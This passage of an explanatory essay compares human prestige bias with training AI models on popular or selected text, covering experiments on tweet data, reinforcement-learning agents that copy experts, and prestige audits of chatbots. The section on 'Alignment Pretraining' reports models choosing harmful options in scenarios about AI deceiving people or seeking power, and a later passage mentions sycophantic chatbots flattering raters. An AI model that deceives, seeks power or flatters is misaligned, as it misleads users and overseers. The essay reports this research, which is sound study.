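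Popularity could affect character through the emotional tone of the tweets. In samples of 5,000 tweets from each set, automated classifiers gave the popular ones an average score of 0.175 for negative feeling, compared with 0.058 for the ignored ones. The average anger score was also higher, at 0.016 compared with 0.003. The team treats these differences as possible causes of the change in personality scores, but hasn't tested whether they produced it.

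The experiment also used very little text. Each set was about a hundred-thousandth the size of the 138 billion tokens used in the larger *DataComp-LM* experiments. That was enough to change the model a lot, but the size of the effect depended on how strongly each example altered the model. When the team made the training updates ten times smaller, the gap between popular and ignored tweets on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. A developer who included popular tweets in a large, varied corpus from the beginning might see a different effect, or none.

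A more direct test would match posts for length, subject, author and number of viewers, so that only the votes differed. Researchers would then measure the trained models' opinions and behaviour as well as their abilities. The popularity-only comparison by Xing and colleagues is a partial step towards this test because it removes the length requirement, but its only measure related to values was compliance with harmful requests.

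### Do values from pretraining last?

Most people use models that have been trained further as assistants, and this training might remove attitudes the models picked up from popular text. In the tweet experiment, further training repaired only part of the damage. After training on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets, Llama still scored 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions.

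Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the same issue with models trained from scratch. They varied the training text about AI, not the popularity of the text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced tempting but harmful options and behaved well. For the third, they added a similar number in which AI systems behaved badly. For the fourth, they filtered out most text about AI.

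The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. Before any assistant training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for the model trained with added examples of good behaviour, 31% for the one trained with most text about AI removed, and 51% for the one trained with added examples of bad behaviour.

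Random answers would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% don't show that either model preferred harmful actions. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence that the added documents created a preference against them. The team had written these documents to match the test situations, but harmful choices also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions they had written no documents about.

All four models then had the same assistant training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. The values learned earlier lasted through this training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

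However, the assistant training contained little that would have changed these values. Its safety examples were mainly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues also didn't test some of the more intensive training methods that large developers use. Their results show that values can survive training aimed at other problems, but leave open whether they would survive a direct attempt to change them.

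The team got much of the benefit without changing the text throughout pretraining. When they added about 500 million tokens of good examples only near the end, the harmful-choice rate after assistant training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when such examples appeared throughout. If the same holds for other values, a small amount of carefully chosen text late in training could offset some of what a model learned from text filtered by popularity.

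Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose harmful options less often after assistant training than the model trained on ordinary text did. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more examples of an unwanted behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to identify and suppress later.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar effect with toxic language. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. More 4chan text made the models more toxic at first. But when the researchers prompted the models to be respectful, or adjusted their internal activity, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on none.

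Their explanation depends on how a model stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8. Moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for medicine, which could harm its medical answers. If the overlap is 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large.

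In a small artificial network, a concept that was rare in the training data became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They couldn't measure entanglement as directly in the language models, but simple classifiers could detect toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan text. A clearer representation would let a developer suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities.

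This is evidence against always removing hostile posts from popular text, although the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text became too high. The method also requires the developer to know which trait to suppress. A developer who expects anger in popular posts can test for it and train against it, but is less likely to notice that a model was trained on too little writing by rural people. Adjusting the model's internal activity wouldn't help much then, because the filter has removed the writing the model would need to learn from.

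## Can a machine learner decide for itself whom to trust or copy?

In the methods described so far, a developer or a crowd picks the examples, and the learner imitates whatever it receives. Some learners, however, develop their own bias about whom to learn from. Researchers have trained simulated agents that discover through trial and error that following an expert helps, and language models that learn to take more from one source than another. Finished chatbots also tend to give higher marks to work from famous institutions, even when nobody has told them to consider where it came from.

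### Learning to follow an expert

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed agents in a grid game called Goal Cycle. An agent must visit three identical-looking tiles in a repeating order that it can't see. The first tile it visits always earns 1 point. After that, the next tile in the order earns 1 point and a wrong tile loses 1.5. A novice shares the grid with experts that pursue their own rewards, and it earns nothing for resembling them.

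The researchers also built in a prestige cue. Each agent's colour shifts from red towards blue as it does well. The colour depends on a running total, c, which the game updates at every step as

c ← 0.99c + r

where r is the latest reward. A penalty resets c to zero.

Even with experts present, every novice trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to stop after the first tile instead of following an expert. The standard update scales with the reward the agent receives, so an agent learns nothing from watching an expert in an episode where it earns no reward. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the novices a second task, predicting what they would see next. To do this well, a novice has to anticipate the expert's movements, so it learns about them even when it earns no reward.

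In most runs with this extra task, the novices eventually outscored the experts. They waited while an expert found the order by trial and error, then followed it, so the expert incurred the penalties. Agents that had the prediction task but trained alone never solved the game.

The penalty mattered too. When the researchers removed it, agents learned to explore for themselves and didn't come to rely on experts. After the first tile, two remain and only one is right. With the penalty, a random guess loses a quarter of a point on average, although it also reveals the order. Without the penalty, the same guess gains half a point on average.

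Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, moved the game to a simulated 3D world with hills and obstacles. Their measure of copying compares the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode (A_full), leaves halfway (A_half) or never appears (A_solo):

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's own score. An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0, one that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves scores about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers scores about 1.

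Their best agent reached 0.85 in open worlds with four goals, with a recording of a human player as the demonstrator. Every world had two equally rewarding routes, one the reverse of the other. In 1,000 trials with a scripted expert, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent was therefore using information from the demonstration, not just playing better because another player was present.

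Agents failed if the team removed the expert, the agent's memory or a training signal that made it keep track of the other player's position. Hiding the expert at intervals during training taught the agent to remember the route. The team also made the worlds harder as the agent improved. When they used only one simple kind of world, the agent first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by experimenting, after which it no longer needed the expert.

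### Poor guides and absent ones

If a guide in Goal Cycle chooses the right tile with probability p, following it earns an average of

p − 1.5(1 − p) = 2.5p − 1.5

per tile. This is positive only if the guide is right more than 60% of the time. An agent whose guides are always good has no reason to learn to check them.

Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent copied its expert uncritically. When the scripted expert switched to a wrong route halfway through an episode, the agent kept following. When the expert showed a wrong route from the start and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating it alone. But the agent could still work out and remember the right route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was random noise. The team blames the uncritical copying on training with near-perfect experts, and expects that a mixture of good, bad and differently motivated experts would teach an agent to choose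 between them.

The evidence that Ndousse and colleagues' agents could choose whom to copy is limited. Novices trained with mediocre experts did better than agents trained alone, but they surpassed those experts in only one run in five. In another test, trained agents shared a maze with an expert and two distractors that moved at random, and the trained agents outperformed the alternatives. But random movement is easy to tell from purposeful movement. A guide that headed confidently for the wrong place would be a harder test. The researchers didn't report removing the colour cue, so we can't tell whether the agents relied on colour, behaviour or both.

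Learning from experts can leave an agent dependent on them. In one run of Goal Cycle, a novice trained only alongside experts played well alone at first, but after about 500,000 episodes its solo performance declined because it had stopped exploring when no expert was present. When the researchers made 75% of the training episodes solo, the agent kept its ability to play both with experts and alone. It also played better alone than agents trained only alone, which had never discovered the order of the goals.

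Bhoopchand and colleagues tested memory within a single episode. Their agent continued to score well for several periods of 900 steps after the expert left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. Hillier and colleagues describe the agent as imitating the expert's plan, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the agent could have memorised a path through the world without learning the order of the goals. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the goals when the expert leaves, to test whether the agent remembers the path or the order.

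Ndousse and colleagues also tested agents from the three-tile game in a four-tile version and two kinds of maze, each with new experts. Agents that had learned to follow experts used the new experts' behaviour. Agents trained by behavioural cloning did worse than the original experts in all three environments, because they had learned only what those experts did in the three-tile game.

### Copying the winner's weights

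Population-based training also spreads successful behaviour, but without the learners observing one another. A developer trains several networks at once with different settings, such as how large each training update is. From time to time, a program compares their scores, overwrites the weights of a poor performer with those of a strong one, and slightly changes the copy's settings. If four networks score 90, 70, 40 and 20, the fourth might restart as a near-copy of the first.

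Across the population, this works like success bias, but no individual network judges which one to copy. The network that receives the weights hasn't observed the winner or compared it with the others, and it gets the winner's flaws along with its skill. It also loses anything useful that it had learned and the winner hadn't. If each score comes from only a few games, the program may spread the weights of a network that was merely lucky.

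### Learning which sources to believe

Language models can develop something closer to selective trust during ordinary training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about famous people, replacing their names with made-up aliases. Some training texts were definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a real name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from the data.

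In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags, and on separate questions and answers about the same aliases. One tag marked reliable definitions, so if a definition with that tag said xyz was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. The answers contradicted definitions with the other, unreliable tag.

In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one, but this time all of them matched the answers the researchers would later look for. If the model's earlier training with the tags made no difference, it should have learned equally well from both kinds.

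The model answered more questions correctly about aliases introduced with the reliable tag than about those introduced with the other tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant", based on 20 repetitions. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the person's name. The loss weighted all the definitions equally, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds about equally well, but it made more use of the definitions tagged as reliable when answering questions.

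One possible explanation concerns the direction of the training updates. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition, which is the direction in parameter space that increases that loss fastest, and g_q the gradient for a related question. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η g_d · g_q

A definition helps more with its question when the gradients for the two point in more similar directions. After the first stage, the gradients for new definitions and their questions were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. This supports the explanation, but the researchers don't know what causes the alignment.

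The model probably doesn't retrieve a source's reputation when it answers. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity couldn't predict which tag had introduced an alias, or even whether the alias had a definition. The tags seem instead to have affected what the model learned from each definition during training.

The model could give a tag's record more weight than the evidence about a particular alias. In a variation on the first stage, one tag marked true definitions only 95% of the time, and the other marked false definitions only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true definitions with the usually unreliable one, even though it had also trained on answers that showed which definitions were true.

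Other results fit the word "trust" less well. On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one, and the researchers can't explain why. On the main task, the effect appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters. It also depended on the person's name coming last in the definition. The researchers found weak versions of the effect in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image classifier, but they haven't tested it on the kind of data developers use to train large models.

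If it does occur there, a model might learn more from an encyclopedia than from an abusive forum without anyone assigning weights to the sources. But a source gains this advantage by agreeing with the rest of the training data, whether or not it is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widely repeated conspiracy theory could make its sources look reliable.

### Do finished models defer to prestige?

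Audits of trained models test whether a famous name changes their judgement of the same work. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as a journal editor and a reviewer for ten published papers. They attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). They used forty names to signal different genders and ethnicities. The audit produced about 400,000 responses, with five kinds of judgement and 50 repetitions of each combination. The model could at first identify who had written six of the papers, so the team altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

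Papers from the less prestigious universities received quality scores about 1.0% lower from the simulated editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The reviewer recommended rejecting them 7.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for papers from the more prestigious universities, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The evidence for the editor's lower scores was stronger, because the difference appeared in physical, biological and social science and remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

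Gender and ethnicity on their own had effects of at most 0.3%. However, the gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, and this result also held after correction.

Howell and colleagues emphasise that naming any author cut the reviewer's rejections by 1.7 points compared with anonymous papers. Deference to prestige doesn't fully explain this, because the penalty for a less prestigious university was only 0.5 points, so by these estimates its papers still did better than anonymous ones. The comparison rests on just 500 anonymous responses for each kind of judgement.

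*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 scenarios, including job applications, research grants and business loans. The models scored candidates from 0 to 10. In the first of three experiments, candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher on average than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

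The second experiment separated prestige from country by including a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige added 0.19 points, and being in the United States added 0.13. The direct comparison between the two new universities was inconclusive.

The third varied the candidate's university and whether the candidate had published in *Nature* or in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits.

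| Journal | MIT | University of Guayaquil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 7.97 | 7.82 | 0.15 |
| Little-known journal | 6.23 | 5.69 | 0.53 |

The journal made a difference of 1.94 points on average, nearly six times as much as the university.

Candidates' names had no statistically significant effect in the first experiment, which used one English, one Latin American and one Arabic name. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that safety training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name but not by institution. This conclusion is too strong, because the largest difference between names could have been as large as 0.20 points given the uncertainty, and they didn't test the models before that training.

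Both audits used small or older models and few institutions. With only one university in each category, features of MIT other than its prestige could explain part of the effect. The ten papers Howell and colleagues used had all passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and an affiliation might matter more for borderline papers. The audits also can't show that popularity filters or human ratings caused the preference, since ordinary web text already associates famous universities with good work.

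### An informative cue, an unfair preference or a wish for status?

A judge who can't fully assess a paper may have good reason to consider where it came from. Suppose a reader's impression of a paper is s, papers from that university have an average quality of μ, and a share k of the variation in impressions reflects real quality. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example of noisy votes, the best estimate of the paper's quality is

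k s + (1 − k) μ

Two identical papers from different universities then receive estimates that differ by (1 − k) times the difference between the universities' averages. If one university's papers are 5 points better on average and k is 0.8, the gap is 1 point out of 100, similar to the editor's penalty in the peer-review audit.

Howell and colleagues argue that this defence fails because the papers were identical, so the affiliation carried no extra information. That is true within the experiment, where they assigned affiliations at random, but the model was given one paper at a time and had no information showing this. A penalty in such an audit therefore doesn't show whether the model is applying a reasonable rule in an artificial setting or has a preference that would remain even if it could judge the paper perfectly.

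In the journal experiment, the university mattered less when the candidate had published in *Nature*, as expected if the models were combining evidence. *Nature* is also highly selective, so publication there is informative about a candidate. But scores for candidates with a *Nature* paper were already high, so the university had less room to raise them.

Some of the associations behind the preference may be wrong. Howell and colleagues asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write CVs for their invented authors. It gave tenure (a permanent academic post) far more often to those at prestigious universities, whereas in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones. This is a reason not to assume that a model's idea of prestige is accurate, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini misjudged the quality of papers.

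A cue can also be informative and still unfair to use. The largest prestige effect by subject in the second experiment was for business loans, at 0.28 points. Even if graduates of famous universities repay loans more often, a lender may have no right to judge an applicant that way. In peer review, where the task is to judge the paper itself, there is evidence that outcomes slightly and unfairly favor prestigious names. It doesn't settle whether reviewers use prestige as a rough guide to quality or just like prestigious names regardless of quality.

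None of these experiments shows that AI systems seek status. The models in the audits judged other people's work and had no status to gain. In Goal Cycle, an agent turned blue by collecting rewards, so one seeking to look successful would have behaved much like one seeking only rewards. To distinguish the two, researchers could test whether an agent would give up some of its reward to turn blue even when the colour brings no later benefit.

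## How does this differ from prestige bias in a human learner?

An agent could in principle copy successful players without caring whether it looks successful itself. In people, the leading theory of prestige links the two. The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White set it out in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), and it has three steps:

1. People who could judge others' skill and copy the most successful picked up more useful knowledge, so natural selection favoured this ability.
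2. Much of a skill is hard to learn from a distance. Learners therefore came to flatter and help skilled people in exchange for time in their company.
3. Once many learners did this, newcomers could see who received the most deference (respect and a willingness to give way) and begin by copying that person, without having to judge anyone's skill.

Prestige bias is a shortcut that newcomers use to choose whom to learn from. Henrich and Gil-White separate prestige, which rests on freely given deference, from dominance, which rests on force or threats. *The Big Man Mechanism*, a paper on prestige and leadership, reports that prestige and dominance rankings were uncorrelated in university sports teams.

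### Copying more than the skill

The theory predicts that people will copy things about a respected person that have nothing to do with why others respect them. The review *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of a good hunter. His success may depend on how he makes his bow, how he tracks animals or how well he sleeps, and he may also wear a magic charm. A learner who can't tell which of these habits matter may do best to copy them all.

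Suppose a share u of the hunter's habits are useful, each worth B to the learner, and each of the others costs C. Copying everything pays if

uB > (1 − u)C

A learner who copies ten habits, two of which add 10 each while the other eight subtract 1 each, gains 20 − 8 = 12. If the eight useless habits subtract 3 each, the learner loses 4. As in the covariance formula, any trait that is more common among esteemed people spreads, whether or not it helped them.

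Jiménez and Mesoudi offer another reason to copy widely. General traits such as intelligence or perseverance may make the same person good at many things. If this is why people copy widely, they should do it most when success in one field goes with success in others, whereas if they do it because they can't tell what matters, they should do it most when the link between actions and results is unclear.

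Henrich and Gil-White acknowledge limits to deference in their paper. In passages quoted in *Trusting the experts*, they say that someone with no interest in grass hockey may not defer to an excellent player, but also that prestigious people have influence beyond their field.

### Experiments with children and adults

*Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) describes the first direct tests of prestige bias in children. In the first experiment, 23 three- and four-year-olds saw a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways, while two bystanders watched only one of the adults for ten seconds. In other clips, each adult appeared alone and showed which food or drink she preferred, how she used a new toy, or which object she called by a made-up name. The children then chose between the same options themselves.

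The odds that a child would follow a particular adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58). If the adults were otherwise equally appealing, this means children followed the watched adult about 61% of the time. The effect was strongest for the new toy, and there was no sign of it for the made-up name.

The second experiment, with 48 children, tested whether the effect carried over from one kind of task to another. Some children saw bystanders watch an adult use objects such as crayons, and others saw them watch her eat and drink. Children followed the watched adult 69% of the time on the same kind of task, but only 52% of the time on the other kind, no different from chance.

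The children didn't seem to know what had influenced them. When the researchers asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 children picked one of the adults, and only 12 of those were right. The children were also no more likely to want the watched adult as a playmate.

In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan recruited 397 adults online to take a quiz in groups of about ten. The quiz covered geography, art, languages and estimating weights. Each of the 100 questions had two possible answers, and participants could answer for themselves or copy someone in their group. During the first 60 questions, anyone who chose to copy saw how well the others had scored on that topic. During the last 40, they saw how often others had copied each person earlier, which was the measure of prestige.

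In this second round, participants first had to choose which of two kinds of information to see. The table shows how often a typical participant chose the first kind, according to the researchers' statistical model, and how often participants copied at all.

| Information on offer | Chose the first | Questions copied |
|---|---|---|
| Times copied on this topic, or on another topic | 95% | 18% |
| Times copied on all topics, or on another topic | 92% | 14% |
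| Times copied on this topic, or on all topics | 94% | 20% |
| Times copied on another topic, or a random ID number | 89% | 7% |

When the only alternative was meaningless, participants used prestige from an unrelated topic, but they rarely copied anyone. These participants averaged 24.8 out of 40 in the second round, while the two groups that could see how often others had copied someone on all topics each averaged 27.4.

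Choosing the more specific information wasn't always better. People's second-round geography scores correlated more strongly with their overall first-round scores (0.59) than with their first-round geography scores (0.47). This is probably because the overall score was based on 60 questions and the geography score on only 15, which participants couldn't have known. Participants had also tried every topic and could see its name, which makes it easier to match the expert to the question. By contrast, the researchers suggest that someone who knows little about science might ask a biologist about physics.

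### Mixed results

Jiménez and Mesoudi judge the evidence for prestige bias to be mixed. The theory predicts, for example, that people will stop relying on prestige once they can see who is successful. In one experiment they review, participants designed virtual arrowheads and tended to copy designs that other players had spent longer looking at. When the game began to show scores as well, participants used both cues about equally, even though looking time was unrelated to success. By contrast, *Trusting the experts* reports that in an earlier quiz by the same research group, people used prestige only when it was related to success and they couldn't see the scores. The arrowhead players may have kept using looking time out of habit, because it had been their only guide to the other players for two rounds.

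For copying prestigious people to be useful, their prestige must also reflect skill. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, people with better reputations as hunters shot more accurately, pulled a bow harder and knew more animal calls, although their eyesight was no sharper. In a Tsimane village in Bolivia, good hunters earned more respect but had no more influence when the community settled disputes. Schooling and fluent Spanish predicted that influence, so hunters seem to have kept their respect after hunting skill became less important in practice.

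Other tests found no prestige bias. In a later experiment by Chudek and others, children aged two to seven watched two adults try to get stickers out of a puzzle box. The children copied unnecessary steps equally often whether or not bystanders had watched the adult, and whether or not she claimed to have succeeded. In another study, attributing a quotation to a famous person such as Vincent van Gogh, rather than an invented one such as Winston Perkins, did not make adults like it more. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that readers can easily judge for themselves whether they like a quotation, and gain nothing by choosing a better one. They expect prestige to matter more when a task is difficult and the result is important to the learner.

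It is also unclear whether prestige bias needs a mechanism of its own. In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees* (2010), Horner, Proctor and colleagues found that chimpanzees shown two equally difficult ways of getting food preferred the one used by an older, higher-ranking demonstrator with a record of success. The result doesn't show which of these characteristics mattered. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggests that evolutionarily ancient processes, not specialized for learning from prestigious individuals, could explain such results in animals and in children up to about five. Chudek and colleagues argue against one version of this idea, that children simply remembered the watched adult better, because the children would then have followed her on every kind of task, and they did not.

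### A person and a trained model compared

The table compares a person who uses prestige bias with a model trained on text that a developer has filtered or weighted by popularity.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The learner | The developer, before training |
| What has the esteem? | A person | Usually a text, sometimes an author or site |
| Does the learner know whom it copies? | Usually, though perhaps not why | Only if the text or a label identifies the source |
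| What does it copy? | Actions and sometimes the goals behind them | Patterns in the text |
| What happens if the source proves unreliable? | The learner can turn to someone else | The weights stay the same unless the developer changes them |
| What does access cost? | Deference, help and time | Nothing to the model |
| How else can it learn? | Trial and error, teaching, family | Further training that the developer chooses |

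The most important difference is that developers select the examples an AI system is trained on, whereas a human learner with prestige bias chooses whom to copy. A closer human comparison would be a pupil whose school buys only prize-winning books. The school has a prestige bias, but the pupil reads whatever is on the shelf and may never have heard of the prizes.

A learner who chooses whom to copy can also change that choice. Suppose a newcomer gives a hunter's reputation as much weight as having seen him succeed on eight of ten hunts. If the newcomer then sees him fail five times in a row, the estimate of his success rate falls from 80% to 8/15, or 53%, and a less famous hunter with a rate of 60% becomes the better choice. A model trained on a popular but unreliable author can't make this correction, because the weighted loss doesn't include whether the author's advice worked. The difference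 isn't absolute, since the arrowhead players kept using an uninformative cue when they had a better one, and some language models have learned to rely less on definitions with a tag that indicates unreliability.

Esteem for a person, unlike esteem for a text, also spreads to their other work. Someone who admires Ana's sourdough recipe may try her advice on yeast, even if nobody voted for it. Weighting posts by their author's total votes has a similar effect, but could spread esteem across more subjects than people do. In the experiments by Chudek's and Brand's groups, prestige had the most influence within the field where someone had earned it. Author weights apply equally to all of Ana's posts unless the developer calculates them separately for each subject.

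People don't always understand the purpose of what they copy, as the children's unnecessary steps with the puzzle box show. Models can misread purposes too. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one study, they told the models that people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which implies that people preferred Tenits. In another, they told the models that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone indifferent between the currencies would. Even then, the models favoured the currency people had chosen when deciding between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that paid in either.

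The researchers describe this as mimicry without logic, but the prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", and a human reader might have drawn the same conclusion. In another study, models given scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, became more loss-averse when the paper reported a stronger effect, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged the models to follow the paper. All these studies tested information in a prompt, so they can't show what a model would learn from the same reports during training.

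In theory, human learners offer deference or help in exchange for access to experts. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a study of students in four-person project groups, where members who thought they had little expertise gave more help to those they saw as experts. They also point out that if many people defer to the same expert, each has little chance of learning from them, so deferring may bring almost no benefit. By contrast, any number of AI models can be trained on the same popular text without limiting its availability to others.

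Deference that takes time and effort is hard to fake, so others can trust it more than a vote, which takes almost no effort, or a GitHub star, which anyone can buy. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners flatter the people they copy, whereas a sycophantic chatbot flatters the people who use or rate it.

Finally, people have many other ways to learn. In the "two-stage" model of social learning, children first learn from family and neighbours, who are easy to reach, and later improve by copying more successful or prestigious people. Among the Jenu Kuruba in South India, boys learn to collect wild honey mainly from relatives, but successful collectors and co-workers become more important as the boys get older. This resembles pretraining on ordinary web text and then fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations, except that the developer decides when to move from one stage to the next.

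A child also learns from far less text than a language model. Hillier and colleagues put GPT-3's training at over 200 billion tokens and an average 12-year-old's exposure at roughly 100 million. They suggest that the difference may partly reflect language models' lack of true imitation, and note that a model has no social surroundings to learn from during training. The adults in the quiz answered at least 80% of the second-round questions from their own knowledge.

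Prestige bias and training on popular examples are most alike in how they affect a group's habits or a corpus as a whole. Both use other people's attention as a stand-in for quality because judging quality directly would take too long, so both can preserve outdated judgements. An old code repository that still has thousands of stars, although programmers have moved on to other tools, is comparable to the respected Tsimane hunter. In both cases, incidental traits also spread along with useful ones, even if the learner doesn't know where the esteem came from. The children who couldn't say whom the bystanders had watched still tended to copy her.

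### Does copying need a motive?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks human and machine imitation work in fundamentally different ways. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he asks why an AI would produce a particular output as part of a competent plan. For a language model, his answer is 99% that people would produce the same output in similar circumstances. For an AI that worked like a human brain, his answer is that the output was part of a plan the AI wanted to carry out because of present and past rewards.

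He writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". A language model writes using the same probabilities it learned for predicting people's text, so learning what people tend to say and learning to say it are the same process. A person, by contrast, can learn to predict a neighbour's complaints about the weather without making similar complaints.

Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to. If all the popular children at school take up skateboarding, a child who admires them may start to think that skateboarding is cool and want to try it. Byrnes attributes such desires partly to social instincts, including an innate drive to feel liked or admired.

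A simple formula, which is not Byrnes's, shows the difference. Suppose a person values an action at

V(a) = R(a) + λA(a)

where R(a) is the benefit or cost of the action itself, A(a) is the approval they expect from people they admire, and λ is how much they care about that approval. If skateboarding costs 1 in bruises and earns 3 in approval, a child with λ = 0.5 values it at 0.5 and takes it up. A child with λ = 0 doesn't, however accurately they can predict what the others will do. A pretrained language model needs no such term. If 70% of the relevant training texts praise skateboarding, an ideal model will praise it 70% of the time.

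This argument is strongest for pretraining. Developers now follow pretraining with a growing amount of reinforcement learning, so the behaviour of a finished assistant or agent depends on what earned rewards as well as on what people would have written. The 99% figure may therefore not apply to these systems.

Byrnes's account of human learning is also open to question. The children with the puzzle box copied unnecessary steps from adults nobody had shown interest in, so copying doesn't always depend on admiration. But they may have copied everything to be safe because they wanted a sticker, which fits the broader claim that people need some motive to copy. Children may also absorb some social behaviour simply because everyone around them behaves that way. If so, human learning is closer to pretraining than Byrnes allows.

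Approval may have a larger role in human learning than Henrich and Gil-White gave it. In their theory, people show respect mainly to gain access to useful knowledge. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, since early in human history, approval and disapproval have also acted as rewards and punishments that pass on norms, and that evolutionary theorists have said little about this. Training a chatbot with human feedback is more like that process than like prestige bias, because people judge the learner's own behaviour.

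Other writers disagree about how much machine imitation can achieve. Hillier and colleagues cite Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) for the view that models which imitate human work cannot surpass the people they learned from. The chess model that sometimes outplayed everyone in its training data counts against a strict version of this limit. Hillier and colleagues also cite a dispute over whether language models can represent what others think and intend (theory of mind). If they can, their imitation could be closer to the kind that takes account of the demonstrator's intentions.

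*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an article on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that predicting people doesn't turn a system into one of them. On this view, humanlike behaviour is a mask, and the process that produces it may not be humanlike at all. This is compatible with Byrnes's account, since a system could reproduce human behaviour by unfamiliar means. Experiments by Tice and colleagues show that adding text about well-behaved AI can change which actions a model chooses on a multiple-choice test, but the answers can't show how humanlike the process behind them is.

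### Can a learner copy the esteemed without wanting esteem?

Comparing AI training with human prestige bias requires distinguishing between a copying rule, copied content and a drive for approval. The copying rule determines whose behaviour a learner copies. The content is the behaviour itself, which may include ambition. A learner with a drive for approval finds it rewarding to be liked or admired, even when this brings no other benefit.

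People can plausibly copy prestigious others without wanting approval. Someone might copy a famous surgeon's technique purely to save more patients. Chudek and colleagues' results suggest the same, because children followed the adult whom bystanders had watched without showing any wish to play with her, and they made their choices after the bystanders were gone. But the children may have wanted to please the experimenter, who was present.

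There are also reasons to expect the rule and the drive to go together. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, people who copied the skilled also evolved a disposition to win their favour. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that people generally want high rank and that, in many societies, people with high rank have more children, so natural selection could have favoured seeking esteem as well as copying those who have it. If Byrnes is right, people copy partly because they want to feel admired. Researchers could test this by measuring whether people who care less about status also rely less on prestige when they have nothing to gain socially from copying.

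The drive can certainly exist without the copying rule. A person may seek admiration by being original, or seek rank by frightening others.

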